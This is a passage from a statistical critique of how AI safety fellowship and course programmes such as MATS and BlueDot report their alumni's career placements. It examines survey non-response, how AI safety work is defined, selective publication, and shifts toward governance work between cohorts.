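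One column of the table gives the share of respondents at an AI safety organisation, and another gives the share at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). The counts below are calculated from those percentages and combine each round with its extension phase, which MATS appears to number separately (8.1 for the extension of 8.0).

| Round | Answers | AI safety organisation | Frontier lab | In both columns, at least |
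|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 30 | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 30 |
| Total | 106 | 101 (95%) | 86 (81%) | 81 (76%) |

At least three-quarters of the respondents are in both columns. Some overlap would make sense if MATS counted a company such as Anthropic as both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. But it is hard to believe that 81% of alumni worked at frontier labs. The Summer 2025 figure is even harder to believe, because 31 of 33 fellows count as being at a frontier lab, though they were still finishing the programme or had just finished it when MATS ran the survey. The columns may record something other than a current job, such as the kinds of employer a respondent would consider, or the answers may have been miscoded.

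The commentary beside the table puts the share at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+", but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. It also says alumni credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV more often than with skills, but research and technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for the CV and 24 for connections.

Even if the two columns were correct, they couldn't separate governance or evaluation jobs from the rest. GovAI, the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research, which works on AI control, could all count as AI safety organisations. A frontier lab employs interpretability researchers, policy staff and people who test models.

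MATS recorded government and academia as employer types but left both out of the table. A government column would help, but it would mix governance with evaluation work, since government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. Kidd wrote that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at an AI safety institute and that several already worked at the British one, and took this as a sign that MATS was good at recruiting "technical governance talent". If jobs were sorted by what they produce, most of those alumni would be in evaluations.

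The 87% figure, too, measures interest in such jobs, and a much smaller number of alumni had taken one. Kidd was arguing about stipends at the time and meant that these alumni would accept government pay, even though governance and policy jobs pay less than machine-learning research.

A usable survey would ask people what kind of work they mainly do, using the same categories that MATS uses for its fellows, and ask about their employer separately. It would also need to handle blank answers carefully. The unofficial analysis counts a blank as a "no", so a government column made the same way would miss any official who skipped the question.

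### MATS's count of all alumni

The broadest MATS figures come from a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, in which Kidd said that 80% of the programme's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and about 98% were employed in some capacity. The total excludes another 200 to 300 people who had only taken part in training programmes that MATS helped to run.

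"Permanent jobs" overstates the result, because Kidd added that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants. He thought that was a fine outcome, and it may well be, but independent researchers were 29% of respondents in the 2024 survey, so the figure could change a lot depending on whether they are counted.

In its call for Summer 2026 applications, MATS gave the same 80% figure for alumni who "work directly in AI safety/security". It now gives 75% for alumni who finished before 2026, who must be nearly the same people. The five-point drop is about 22 people. They may have left the field, or MATS may have checked again and counted more strictly.

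Neither figure is broken down by kind of work. According to the call, around 10% of alumni, or about 45 people, had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It lists six of these, followed by "and more!" Kidd classified three of them in the interview. He grouped Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, with evaluations, and put Timaeus and Simplex under interpretability. So the founders went into at least two of the fields at issue, but the list is incomplete and doesn't show what share went into each.

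### BlueDot's tracing of its 2022 course

BlueDot used a different method for its 2022 alignment course, which received 450 applications and offered 342 people a place. From their application forms, which included career plans and a CV or LinkedIn profile, staff judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later, staff checked LinkedIn, personal websites, blogs and similar sources for signs that each person had done work motivated by AI safety. They also sent out a survey in January 2024.

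BlueDot found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start. It gave the share as 37%, although 123 of 342 is 36%.

Looking people up has a big advantage over a survey because it also counts people who would ignore the email. But a person with no public profile would probably count as not working in the field, and BlueDot's staff, who had an interest in the result, decided what counted as a sign of safety work. The rise from 5% to 36% also doesn't measure the course's effect because, by BlueDot's account, 85 of the 105 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20, about 6% of those accepted, had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

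The original title of BlueDot's write-up described a change in the share of people "having an impact". One reader objected that the numbers measured only how many people now identified as working on AI safety, and that people could have an impact in plenty of ways that BlueDot wouldn't count as AI safety work. The same reader liked the course but found the write-up too much like marketing to trust. Another reader had thought the two percentages came from courses in different years. BlueDot changed the title to "working on AI safety".

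The objection was fair, and the new title fits the data. It still treats "AI safety" as a single category, which is a pity, because this is the best group in the public record for studying a shift toward governance. All 342 were accepted onto an alignment course before BlueDot taught governance, so a governance job would be a real change from what they came to study. BlueDot's staff must have seen most of the 123 people's job titles, and could sort them into alignment, interpretability, evaluations and governance in an afternoon or two.

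At least one graduate of BlueDot Impact's alignment course has moved into policy work. A testimonial on BlueDot's course page, *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*, lists her as an AI policy manager at the Responsible AI Institute. BlueDot chose the testimonials, though, and she may have taken a later round of the course.

### BlueDot's newer claims

BlueDot Impact's later figures cover far more people and come with much less explanation. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022 and that around 1,000 of them (about 20%) worked in "high-impact jobs" at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute. It now claims on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course".

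The 36%, 20% and 25% figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall and then a recovery. The first is the share of accepted applicants working full-time on AI safety about two years later. The second covers AI policy and biosecurity as well as technical safety, and includes people who had only recently finished. The third counts "roles", which could include fellowships and part-time positions, and it is a share of graduates, who are fewer than the people accepted. If only half of those who start a course graduate, then 25% of graduates is 12.5% of starters. BlueDot doesn't say whether it got the two newer figures by looking people up, asking them, or estimating.

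BlueDot also claims on its home page that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be over 2,500 people. They would make up a very large part of the field unless "impactful roles" covers much more than working to make AI go well. It probably does, since some of the courses are in biosecurity. The number would also be smaller if BlueDot counts only people who completed a course as graduates.

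Kidd's account of the wider job market is another reason for caution. In the interview he cited an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year, and said he believed applications to BlueDot were growing by something like 370% a year. If the number of newcomers grows that much faster than the number of jobs, the share who find one should fall, unless the programme selects people better or counts a wider range of jobs.

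The 25% may also depend on which course gets the credit. Someone who finishes AGI Strategy in January, finishes a governance course in April and starts a policy job in September found a role within six months of the second course but not the first. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to help people leave their jobs and move into the field. If it counts people living on those grants, the 25% partly measures its own spending.

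### What the lists of names show

GovAI's list of employers has no head counts, so it cannot be coded. IAPS gave a next step for all twelve of its 2024 fellows, whose programme ended that October. Five had more than one destination, such as a think tank and a university, and the table uses the first one IAPS listed.

| Next step | Fellows | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank or policy non-profit | 7 | Six in governance, one in AI forecasting |
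| Government or United Nations body | 2 | One in AI governance, one in cybersecurity policy |
| University | 1 | Governance |
| Company | 1 | Managing a responsible-AI programme |
| No post yet | 1 | Looking for a role in UK AI policy |

All twelve people had just finished a policy fellowship, and eight of them (67%) were clearly going into AI governance. The share rises to 100% if the forecaster, the cybersecurity adviser, the programme manager and the person still looking are included, so it depends on how those four are classified. None of the twelve took a job testing models. One was going to write policy briefs on outside involvement in model evaluations, which counts as governance if jobs are sorted by what they produce.

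The list also shows that a next step may have little to do with the programme. Of the twelve alumni, three were continuing in positions they already held, five had started something new, three had something lined up, and one was still planning. Three of the twelve went to The Future Society, the non-profit that had hosted them and whose projects they had worked on during the fellowship.

The list also doesn't show a shift from alignment theory. At most three of the twelve came from engineering or computer science, and none of them had a background in alignment theory.

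ERA lists employers for 27 alumni. Eleven work at policy organisations, including four at GovAI and two at the think tank RAND. Four work at government AI institutes, three in Britain and one in the United States, and one works at Apollo Research. Five work at organisations that do or once did mainly technical research. The other six work at places such as a funder, a university and a magazine.

That gives 41% in policy organisations and 19% in places that mainly test models. An employer's name doesn't always show what kind of work someone does, though. The group of five includes someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known organisation for alignment theory. Kidd has described its current staff as mostly technical governance researchers and communications people, so this person may belong with the policy group. One of the four at GovAI had moved to AI governance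 at Microsoft by the time ERA wrote its longer profile of her.

ERA hand-picked the 27 alumni, but the bigger problem is that it doesn't give the subject each one studied as a fellow. Someone now at a policy organisation may have come to ERA to work on policy, so the 41% doesn't show whether anyone changed direction.

Some of these destinations are also training posts. The alumna who moved to Microsoft had been a GovAI Research Scholar, and one IAPS fellow went on to a fellowship at RAND. If a programme reports such a move as a placement, it counts a person whom the next programme counts as a newcomer.

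### The lag between intake and placement

The table sets out when each group entered its programme and when somebody checked on it.

| Figure | Admitted | Checked | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first survey | Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023 | 2024 | 72 | 49% in alignment or control, 29% independent |
| BlueDot, tracing | 2022 | 2024 | 342 | 36% in AI safety |
| IAPS, list of fellows | 2024 | Within months of the end | 12 | 67% to 100% in governance |
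| BlueDot, job advertisement | From 2022 | 2025 | About 5,000 | About 20% in "high-impact jobs" |
| MATS, second survey | Summer 2023 to Summer 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | 106 | Not usable |
| MATS, all alumni | Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2025 | January 2026 | 446 | 80% in AI safety |

MATS's 2024 survey came out after the programme had begun recruiting governance mentors in earnest, but every respondent had joined before then. The results couldn't have shown the change in the cohorts even if the survey's answers had included governance.

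Figures that cover all alumni show the shift even more slowly. MATS's three rounds from Summer 2024 to Summer 2025 had 21 to 25 governance fellows in total, or about 5% of the 446 alumni that Kidd counted in January 2026. If all of them had taken governance jobs and nobody else had, governance would have made up 5% of all alumni's jobs, while governance fellows made up about 10% of recent cohorts. The rounds with no governance fellows would keep lowering the all-alumni figure for years.

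The newest cohorts already had a different mix from the average of the 446. In the interview, Kidd said the mix for Winter 2025-26, the programme then running, was roughly 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. He was answering a question about mentors, and the figures add up to 102%, so they aren't a count of fellows. He also said governance's share had stayed the same, give or take a few percent, for two years. Those fellows' jobs will appear in placement figures from about 2027.

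Placements can also change much faster than intake, for instance when a new government institute starts hiring. Hiring elsewhere can instead draw alumni toward technical work, whatever they had studied. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR AI, a research non-profit, was doubling. A placement figure for one date therefore reflects both the programme's choices several years earlier and the jobs open at the time.

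Checking each cohort after the same interval would separate the two better. MATS tried this on a small scale for a retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, surveying and interviewing 18 fellows about five months after the programme. BlueDot's six-month figure would also work if BlueDot published it for each round and divided it by kind of work. With a one-year interval, the eight governance fellows of Winter 2024-25 could have been checked in spring 2026, but the fellows of Summer 2026 won't be due until August 2027.

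## How far the self-reported figures can be trusted

Even if a programme checked every cohort after the same interval, its figures could mislead. Some alumni don't answer surveys, somebody has to decide which jobs count as AI safety work, and programmes choose which results to publish. Chance also affects the percentages for small cohorts.

### Alumni who don't answer

MATS surveyed about 157 alumni in 2024, and 72 (46%) answered. Of those, 56 (78%) said they were doing alignment or control research, either in a job or internship or on their own. The true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the roughly 85 who didn't answer were doing such research.

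The gap between the two bounds equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 54 percentage points. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it.

The late answers, which MATS left out of its statistics, also suggest that its figures may understate how many alumni work on making AI more capable. Two of the three alumni who reported such work answered late. MATS mentioned only "several" other late respondents, so the rate among late respondents was much higher than the one in 72 it reported. Survey researchers often treat late respondents as a rough stand-in for people who never answer. The numbers are tiny, but MATS could test the pattern by publishing all the late answers together.

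The survey is nearly useless for estimating how many people were in governance. Anywhere from none to all of the 15 respondents who ticked no alignment or capabilities answer and the 85 people who didn't reply could have been in governance. The share could therefore be anything from zero to 64% (100 of 157 people), and the upper figure assumes that no governance researcher ticked "alignment/control". The direction of the bias is also unclear. Someone who had moved to a ministry might have ignored a survey that asked about alignment publications, which would make governance look smaller than it was.

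A response rate of 46% is ordinary for this kind of survey. *The Role of Gender in the Employment, Career Perception and Research Performance*, a study of recent PhD graduates in the Netherlands, had a sample of 2,193 people, who received up to three reminders. About 52% started the questionnaire and 44% finished it.

Looking up non-respondents narrows the range much faster than sending reminders. Each one MATS traced would narrow it by about 0.6 percentage points, so finding 60 of the 85 would leave a range of 16 points. MATS could also trace a random sample of non-respondents. If it found 20 and 12 of them worked on alignment, the estimate for all 157 would be about 68%, with a 95% range of roughly 57% to 78%.

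Universities have shown that tracing can reach nearly everyone. *From goal to outcome* reports career outcomes for 95% of one institution's biomedical PhD alumni, going back to 1997. One team member searched Google, LinkedIn, publication databases and institutional websites, and two more looked for anyone the first could not find. With the same coverage, the range for MATS's alumni would be only about five points wide. MATS's early alumni may be harder to trace than people with doctorates, but there are far fewer of them.

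MATS's call for Winter 2025-26 applications gives an 80% placement rate in "AI safety/security" for alumni who finished before 2025. If well supported, that rate would resolve the non-response problem. If it also held for the first four rounds, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents (82%) must have been in the field, a slightly higher share than among respondents. However, "AI safety/security" is broader than the survey's two alignment answers, so the placement rate and the survey result aren't directly comparable.

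### Who decides what counts

How a survey defines AI safety work can change the result as much as non-response can. When MATS followed up the fellows who had extended their Winter 2023-24 projects, 18 of 36 answered. Of those, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The share of respondents working in AI safety was therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether part-time work counts.

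The 2024 survey had similar borderline cases. One alumnus was a postdoc on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time, and another had gone back to a PhD to develop an idea from MATS. A third wanted to "continue to work on AI policy in the US government". MATS noted that many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work, but it published only a selection of these answers. Sorting the full set by subject would be the quickest way to get a governance figure from the survey, though it would cover only the people who answered.

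Organisations usually benefit from defining placements broadly, so self-reporting probably inflates placement rates. Its effect on the reported mix of research, governance and evaluation work is harder to predict, because a technical programme and a policy institute may classify the same person differently.

Comparing two records of the same group can also reveal errors of this kind. In December 2024, the follow-up of the 36 extension fellows found only one respondent at a frontier lab, in a role outside safety. None of the respondents who had planned to join such a lab had clearly done so. In MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025, all four respondents from that extension are in the frontier-lab column. A few may have been hired in the meantime, but the comparison is another reason to doubt that the column records current jobs.

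The unofficial analysis counts blanks as "no", which lowers every share. In the Dutch survey, 173 of the 1,133 people who started (15%) dropped out before the end. If the same proportion of MATS respondents dropped out before a question about government jobs and were all counted as "no", a 20% share among those who answered would come out as 17%. MATS could check this by publishing the number of blanks for each question and calculating shares only from people who answered.

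On the front page of its analysis, MATS recommends treating the alumni survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer. That may be right for the share who stay in AI safety, where this bias probably raises the figure more than the blanks lower it. There is no reason to assume the same for the share in governance. Engaged alumni could be disproportionately in technical jobs, which would lower the governance figure, and the blanks would lower it further.

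University researchers reduce these problems by defining their categories before they look at anyone's job. *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* describes training student researchers with pilot searches and practice in classifying jobs. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting* describes how the University of British Columbia recorded each graduate's employment sector separately from their job title. In AI safety, recording the two separately would prevent a policy researcher at Anthropic from being counted as technical because of their employer. Two coders could also classify the jobs independently and report how often they disagreed, which would show how much the result depends on judgement.

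### What programmes choose to publish

Programmes write about their results partly to attract applicants and funders. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ERA and Astra but not GovAI or IAPS. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and none had specified its outcome measures before a cohort ran. She found some of the highest figures in documents with the least explanation. LASR Labs, a training programme, claimed only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gave its 70% figure only in a donation appeal.

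BlueDot's unexplained 25% placement claim fits this pattern, but MATS is more open. It published the response rate of its 2024 survey and quoted alumni who thought the programme had harmed their careers. After the extension, it reported that three of the 18 respondents were unemployed and called this a partial failure of its support for departing fellows.

A commenter writing for MATS objected to Thomas-Walters's suggestion that the richest programmes share the least. The commenter said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. If these investigations exist, the best evidence on MATS's alumni may already be in a funder's files. That would also explain why a well-funded programme has little need to publish an outside evaluation.

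The public record of individual rounds is patchy, and what is missing differs between programmes.

| Programme | Public retrospectives and reports | Apparent gaps |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2023, Winter 2023-24 and the spring 2024 extension | No full retrospective for the first three rounds, or for any main round from Summer 2024 onward |
| BlueDot | Career tracing for the 2022 alignment course, an impact report for 2023 and a retrospective on the June 2024 alignment course | No retrospective for any round of the governance course |
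| GovAI | Annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and posts on fellows' projects | No count of fellows by topic |

The MATS gap is the most serious because it starts at about the time governance entered the programme. The last full retrospective on a main round, by Rocket and colleagues, covers the winter before MATS took its first sizeable group of governance mentors. The later breakdown for Winter 2024-25 comes from a post about choosing mentors. MATS wrote the post so that potential funders and collaborators could trust the process, which gave it a reason to emphasise the variety of its research. MATS also called some of the fellow counts provisional, although it expected the totals for each track to be correct.

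It is hard to tell whether this selection raises or lowers governance's reported share. If a programme publishes its mix mainly when it has just become more varied, readers will see the rises and miss any later falls. The Summer 2025 posters partly guard against this because anyone can sort them, and they show governance at about the same level as the winter before. Sorting the Winter 2025-26 posters would show whether the share has changed since then without being reported.

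Selective publication is much less likely to distort counts of fellows than placement rates, because fellows can be named and counted. For example, GovAI planned for more than 60 fellows in 2025 and reported a record 74, about twice as many as in 2024. Anyone can check that number against GovAI's posts about the fellows' projects. The same report also gives alumni destinations, including the US Senate, but these may be typical or may be the best examples.

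### Eight fellows out of 77

In Winter 2024-25, 8 of MATS's 77 fellows (10.4%) worked under governance mentors. MATS counted every fellow, so as a description of that cohort the figure has no sampling error and needs no confidence interval.

Uncertainty comes in when the cohort stands for something wider, such as the share of governance fellows that MATS's way of choosing people tends to produce. A different adviser's score, a mentor who withdrew or a fellow who took another offer could have made it six or eleven. One way to express this is to suppose that each place had the same underlying chance *p* of going to governance, and to ask which values of *p* are compatible with eight out of 77. The Wilson interval keeps every *p* for which

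|8/77 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/77).

The result is about 5% to 19%. The true tendency could therefore have been half the observed share or nearly double it.

The calculation treats fellows as if MATS had drawn them one at a time, but they are grouped into streams. Counting each mentor as one draw instead gives six governance mentors out of 38, with an interval of 7% to 30% for the governance share of mentors. But if MATS had reserved a fixed number of places for governance, chance would have played a smaller role than either interval assumes. MATS used scores, advice and some adjustments for variety, so the role of chance was probably somewhere between these cases.

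The same method applies to the change between two rounds. The last column combines the Wilson intervals of both cohorts. The counts for Winter 2023-24 are approximate because Kidd gave percentages.

| Research area | Winter 2023-24, of 63 | Winter 2024-25, of 77 | 95% range for the change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28 | 18 | Fall of 5 to 36 points |
| Oversight & control | 11 | 24 | Between a fall of 1 and a rise of 27 |
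| Evaluations | 11 | 17 | Between a fall of 9 and a rise of 17 |
| Governance | 0 | 8 | Rise of 3 to 19 points |

The fall in interpretability and the arrival of governance are too large to put down to chance. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for governance because MATS had no governance mentors in the earlier round. The growth in oversight and control is borderline on these two cohorts alone, but their 34% share of the named fellows in Summer 2025 makes a real rise more likely. The change in evaluations could easily be noise, so it is weak evidence for or against the common view that evaluations work has grown.

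Pooling Winter 2024-25 with the poster count for Summer 2025 gives 16 governance fellows out of 165 and narrows the interval to 6–15%. But a pooled figure can't show whether the share changed between the two rounds, so it is better for estimating the overall share than for dating a shift.

### When a biased survey still shows the direction

A common defence of opt-in surveys is that they can still show the direction of a trend, even if the levels are wrong, as long as the same kinds of people ignore the survey every year.

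Self-reported figures can show a real rise in governance work even if governance alumni are more likely to answer, as long as the ratio between their response rate and that of other alumni is the same in each cohort. Suppose alumni in governance answer at a rate *a* and all other alumni answer at a rate *b*. The odds that a respondent works in governance are then the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. If governance alumni are one and a half times as likely to answer, a true rise from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 14% to 27%.

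If the response rate of fellows in governance and evaluation work changes relative to that of other fellows, the survey can show a trend that never happened. For example, suppose the true share of fellows in this work is 10% in both years. If the ratio of their response rate to that of other fellows goes from 0.8 to 1.5, the reported share rises from 8% to 14%. A fall in the overall response rate doesn't create a false trend if both groups' rates fall by the same proportion.

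MATS's 2024 and 2025 surveys don't appear to be comparable, mainly because the mix of respondents changed. The 2024 survey had 72 respondents from the first four rounds. The 2025 analysis lists ten respondents from Summer 2023 and leaves out 17 from outside the rounds it covered, so at most 27 came from the first four rounds. The response rate also fell, from 46% in 2024 to about 28% in 2025, if the 123 answers came from the 446 alumni that Kidd cited on The Cognitive Revolution. That fall alone would not make the surveys incomparable.

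Recent fellows were also more likely to answer. The table lists ten respondents whose latest round was Summer 2023, which had 60 fellows (17%), and 33 whose latest round was Summer 2025, which had 98 (34%). Some Summer 2023 fellows may be counted under later rounds because they returned, but probably too few to explain the difference. If recent cohorts also contain more governance fellows, pooling all the answers will exaggerate governance's share of alumni.

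Time since graduation also matters. In the 2025 survey, all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension had published something since MATS, compared with 33% to 40% of those from Summer 2025. The Summer 2025 fellows had only just finished, so this gap is weak evidence that they are less productive. Job figures have the same problem, since a fellow may need a year to move from a grant into a government post.

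The ratio may also have changed because MATS changed. In 2024, an alumnus working on policy got a survey with no option for policy work, from a programme with a history in "alignment theory" and almost no governance fellows. In 2026, someone in the same job would get the survey from a programme with a governance track, and might be more likely to answer. The next survey could then show more alumni in governance even if the true share had stayed the same. Response rates by track would test this, but none are public.

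The defence would be reasonable for a survey that MATS sent to every cohort 12 months after it finished, with the same questions and similar response rates in each track. It might also hold for the fall in MATS's headline placement rate from 80% to 75%, if MATS used the same sources and definition both times.

### Checks from outside the programmes

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the largest independent attempt to trace alumni. Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI, 84 from ERA and 12 from IAPS. About 80% were working in AI safety, in line with MATS's own figure.

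The agreement offers limited reassurance because Clay found only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimated at a third to a half of all alumni. If the profiles cover half, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if they cover a third, the range is 27% to 93%. One commenter pointed out that 218 profiles fall far short of MATS's 446 alumni, and suspected that people who had left the field were more likely to be missing. The commenter also suggested that senior people might remove the fellowship from their profiles to avoid unsolicited messages.

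Clay's sample also includes people who were still in a fellowship, and they count as working in AI safety almost by definition. He judged each case by eye with help from AI tools, and called the 80% figure directional. It has the same two weaknesses as the programmes' own figures, because some people are missing and the definition of AI safety work is loose, although Clay had no stake in any one programme's result. He offered to share the dataset with researchers, who could code each person's job as governance, evaluations, interpretability or theory and produce the first placement figures by subject across several programmes.

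Archived mentor pages are better for checking the mix of research a programme offered, because MATS reuses text across its live pages, which makes them unsuitable. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and seven mentors, which fills in one of the missing cohort sizes, but it dates a well-known fellows' post about anomalous tokens, published in early 2023, to April 2026. An archived copy from 2022 would list the seven mentors without later additions.

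MATS confirmed that the Summer 2024 list changed within days of the winter retrospective, so the best copy to use is one from the first week of the round. Even that copy will show streams rather than fellows.

Coding published projects comes closer to what fellows did, but it misses those who publish nothing. About 75% of the fellows in the spring 2024 extension published their work in some form, and 68% of respondents to the 2024 survey had published alignment research during or after MATS. Governance fellows may be missing more often than others, since some write confidential memos for officials. If so, counting papers would understate governance work. Nearly every fellow presents a symposium poster or talk, so coding these avoids most of the problem and is the best available check for MATS. GovAI's posts on fellows' projects could be used in the same way to separate evaluation work from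 other governance work.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the size of the whole field without relying on the programmes. It estimates that the equivalent of 300 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical work, rising to 600 and 500 by 2025. The non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%, which supports a shift toward governance in the field as a whole. But "non-technical" may include jobs other than governance, evaluation work presumably counts as technical, and the new people may not have come through a fellowship. The estimates also rely on the author's judgement of how many people work at each organisation.

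None of these checks can show whether a fellowship changed anyone's career direction. To find out, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, about 18 months after the decision. If both groups moved into governance jobs at the same rate, the job market would be more likely than the fellowship to be the cause. She thinks most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their data. Applicants gave their details for an admission decision, so the programmes would also need their consent or a documented legal basis to use the records this way.

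## Estimating when and how fast the mix changed

MATS had no governance mentors in its Winter 2023-24 cohort, which ended in March 2024. A year later, 8 of its 77 fellows (10%) worked under a governance mentor, so MATS added governance mentors between March 2024 and the following winter. Two cohorts are enough to estimate when governance mentoring began, but not how fast it grew.

### How quickly governance arrived at MATS

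Several histories fit the two figures equally well. The governance share of MATS could have risen to 10% in summer 2024 and stayed there, risen to 5% in the summer and 10% in the winter, or stayed at zero until the winter. The average change was ten points a year, but the two figures don't show whether the increase was steady, so they don't support extrapolating to 50% by Winter 2028-29.

Governance probably made up 6% to 10% of the summer 2024 cohort, which came before the second figure, so most of the step had happened by then. In the summer 2025 cohort, which came after it, governance made up 9% of the fellows named on posters.

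A straight line fitted to the four cohorts (0%, about 8%, 10% and 9%) rises by about six points a year and predicts 14% for Winter 2025-26. Kidd's rough figure for that round was 10% of mentors, and he said the share had hardly moved in two years. A single rise followed by a plateau fits these figures better than steady growth.

The Summer 2026 cohort can't settle whether the governance share is following a linear trend or has reached a plateau. The linear trend predicts a share of 17% and the plateau about 10%, and both are below the upper limit set by the offers MATS made. That limit is 29% if the two governance tracks are added together, or 21% if people who ticked both are counted once.

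The step dates MATS's success in recruiting governance mentors, which it had been trying to do since Winter 2022-23.

### Where to start counting evaluations

Whether the share of evaluation work rose or fell depends on which cohort is the starting point. The table gives the change in percentage points for each starting cohort.

| From | To | Evaluations | Governance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
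| Summer 2023 | Winter 2024-25 | −11 (33% to 22%) | +10 | −1 |
| Summer 2023 | Summer 2025 | −14 (33% to 19%) | +9 | −5 |
| Winter 2023-24 | Winter 2024-25 | +4 (18% to 22%) | +10 | +14 |
| Winter 2023-24 | Summer 2025 | +1 (18% to 19%) | +9 | +10 |

MATS appears to have moved toward evaluations if the comparison starts in Winter 2023-24, but away from them if it starts six months earlier, and neither starting point is reliable.

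Summer 2023 projects could count under several topics. This could explain the whole fall in evaluations' share from 33% to 22% only if a third of the projects listed under evaluations were mainly about something else. Interpretability gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. In Winter 2023-24, it featured in 52% of talks but 44% of fellows worked on it, so the looser count was about 1.2 times the stricter one. Dividing the Summer 2023 figure by 1.2 gives 28%, which is higher than in any later cohort with a count of fellows. Evaluations' share probably fell between the summer and the winter, but by less than the published 11 percentage points.

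Winter 2023-24 is also a poor baseline, because interpretability's share of the MATS cohort peaked then. That left less room for everything else, so almost any other subject appears to grow if the series starts there. The same peak exaggerates the decline in interpretability. Its share did fall from 44% to 23%, but part of that drop may be a return to something like the Summer 2023 level, for which nobody has published a comparable figure.

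Governance is not affected by this choice because the mentor lists of both rounds had no governance researchers.

### Counting governance and evaluations together

Governance and evaluation work could reasonably be counted as one category, because many evaluations exist to inform regulators or company safety policies, and the line between the two depends on the classifier. In Winter 2024-25, 25 of the 77 fellows (32%) were in this combined category, compared with 18% the winter before.

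Combining governance and evaluations makes the change look bigger and hides where it came from. Governance rose from zero and accounted for 10 of the 14 points. Evaluations accounted for the other four, a change that chance could easily have produced. A reader told that "governance and evaluations" had nearly doubled would reasonably assume that both had grown a lot. Measured from Summer 2023, the combined category doesn't grow at all.

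A combined governance and evaluations category may soon be the only one available, because MATS's *Autumn 2026* has no evaluations track and MATS's *Policy and Governance* treats evaluations as one of several governance mechanisms. Extending the separate series to later cohorts would require sorting the projects individually.

The trend in alignment theory depends as much on definitions as the trend in evaluations does on dates. By Summer 2025 the strict series had fallen from 8% to 6% or 7%, and the broader agency series from 13% to 10%. The share appears to rise only if the two series are joined, going from 8% at the start of the strict series to 13% at the start of the broader one.

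Two findings hold for every choice of start date, end date and category. Governance grew from zero to a share of roughly 7% to 14%, mostly within 2024. Evaluations already made up at least 18% of MATS in 2023, so they were not a new category that displaced theory. Whether evaluations grew, and how much theory's share changed, depend on the dates and categories chosen.

### Splitting a pooled change in two

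MATS is only one programme, and most of the new governance places were in others. When programmes are pooled, the overall mix can shift just because some programmes grow relative to others. A standard formula separates this composition effect from changes within the programmes.

Let *sᵢ* be the governance share of programme *i* and *wᵢ* its weight, meaning its share of all the places in the pool. The pooled governance share *S* is the sum of *wᵢ* × *sᵢ*. Its change between two dates is

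Δ*S* = Σ (average *wᵢ*) × Δ*sᵢ* + Σ (average *sᵢ*) × Δ*wᵢ*

where each average is the mean of the programme's values at the two dates. The first sum is the part from inside programmes, and the second is the part due to their relative growth. Using averages makes the two parts add up exactly. With the starting weights in the first sum and the starting shares in the second, there would be a leftover term that belongs to neither.

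For example, if the first IAPS fellowship, which had 12 fellows in 2024, all in governance, is pooled with MATS's two winter cohorts, the governance share rises from 0% (0 of 63 fellows) in the first winter to 22.5% (20 of 89) in the second.

| Programme | Weight | Governance share | Part from inside | Part from growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 100% to 86.5% | 0% to 10.4% | 93.3% × 10.4 = 9.7 | 5.2% × −13.5 = −0.7 |
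| IAPS | 0% to 13.5% | 100% throughout | 0 | 100% × 13.5 = 13.5 |
| Total | | | 9.7 points | 12.8 points |

More than half of the rise comes from adding a programme that could only ever admit governance fellows.

IAPS had no fellows at the first date, so its governance share then is undefined. The table sets it to 100% because IAPS was a governance programme that had not opened yet. Setting it to 0% would change the split to 16.4 points from shifts inside programmes and 6.0 from growth, as though IAPS had moved technical fellows into policy. The total is the same under either convention, so a reader can't tell from the two parts alone which one was used.

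### The same calculation with GovAI included

The example leaves out GovAI, the largest governance fellowship in the record. GovAI reports by calendar year and MATS ran two rounds a year, so including GovAI requires matching the periods. The next table pairs each GovAI and IAPS year with the MATS rounds that began that summer and the following winter.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
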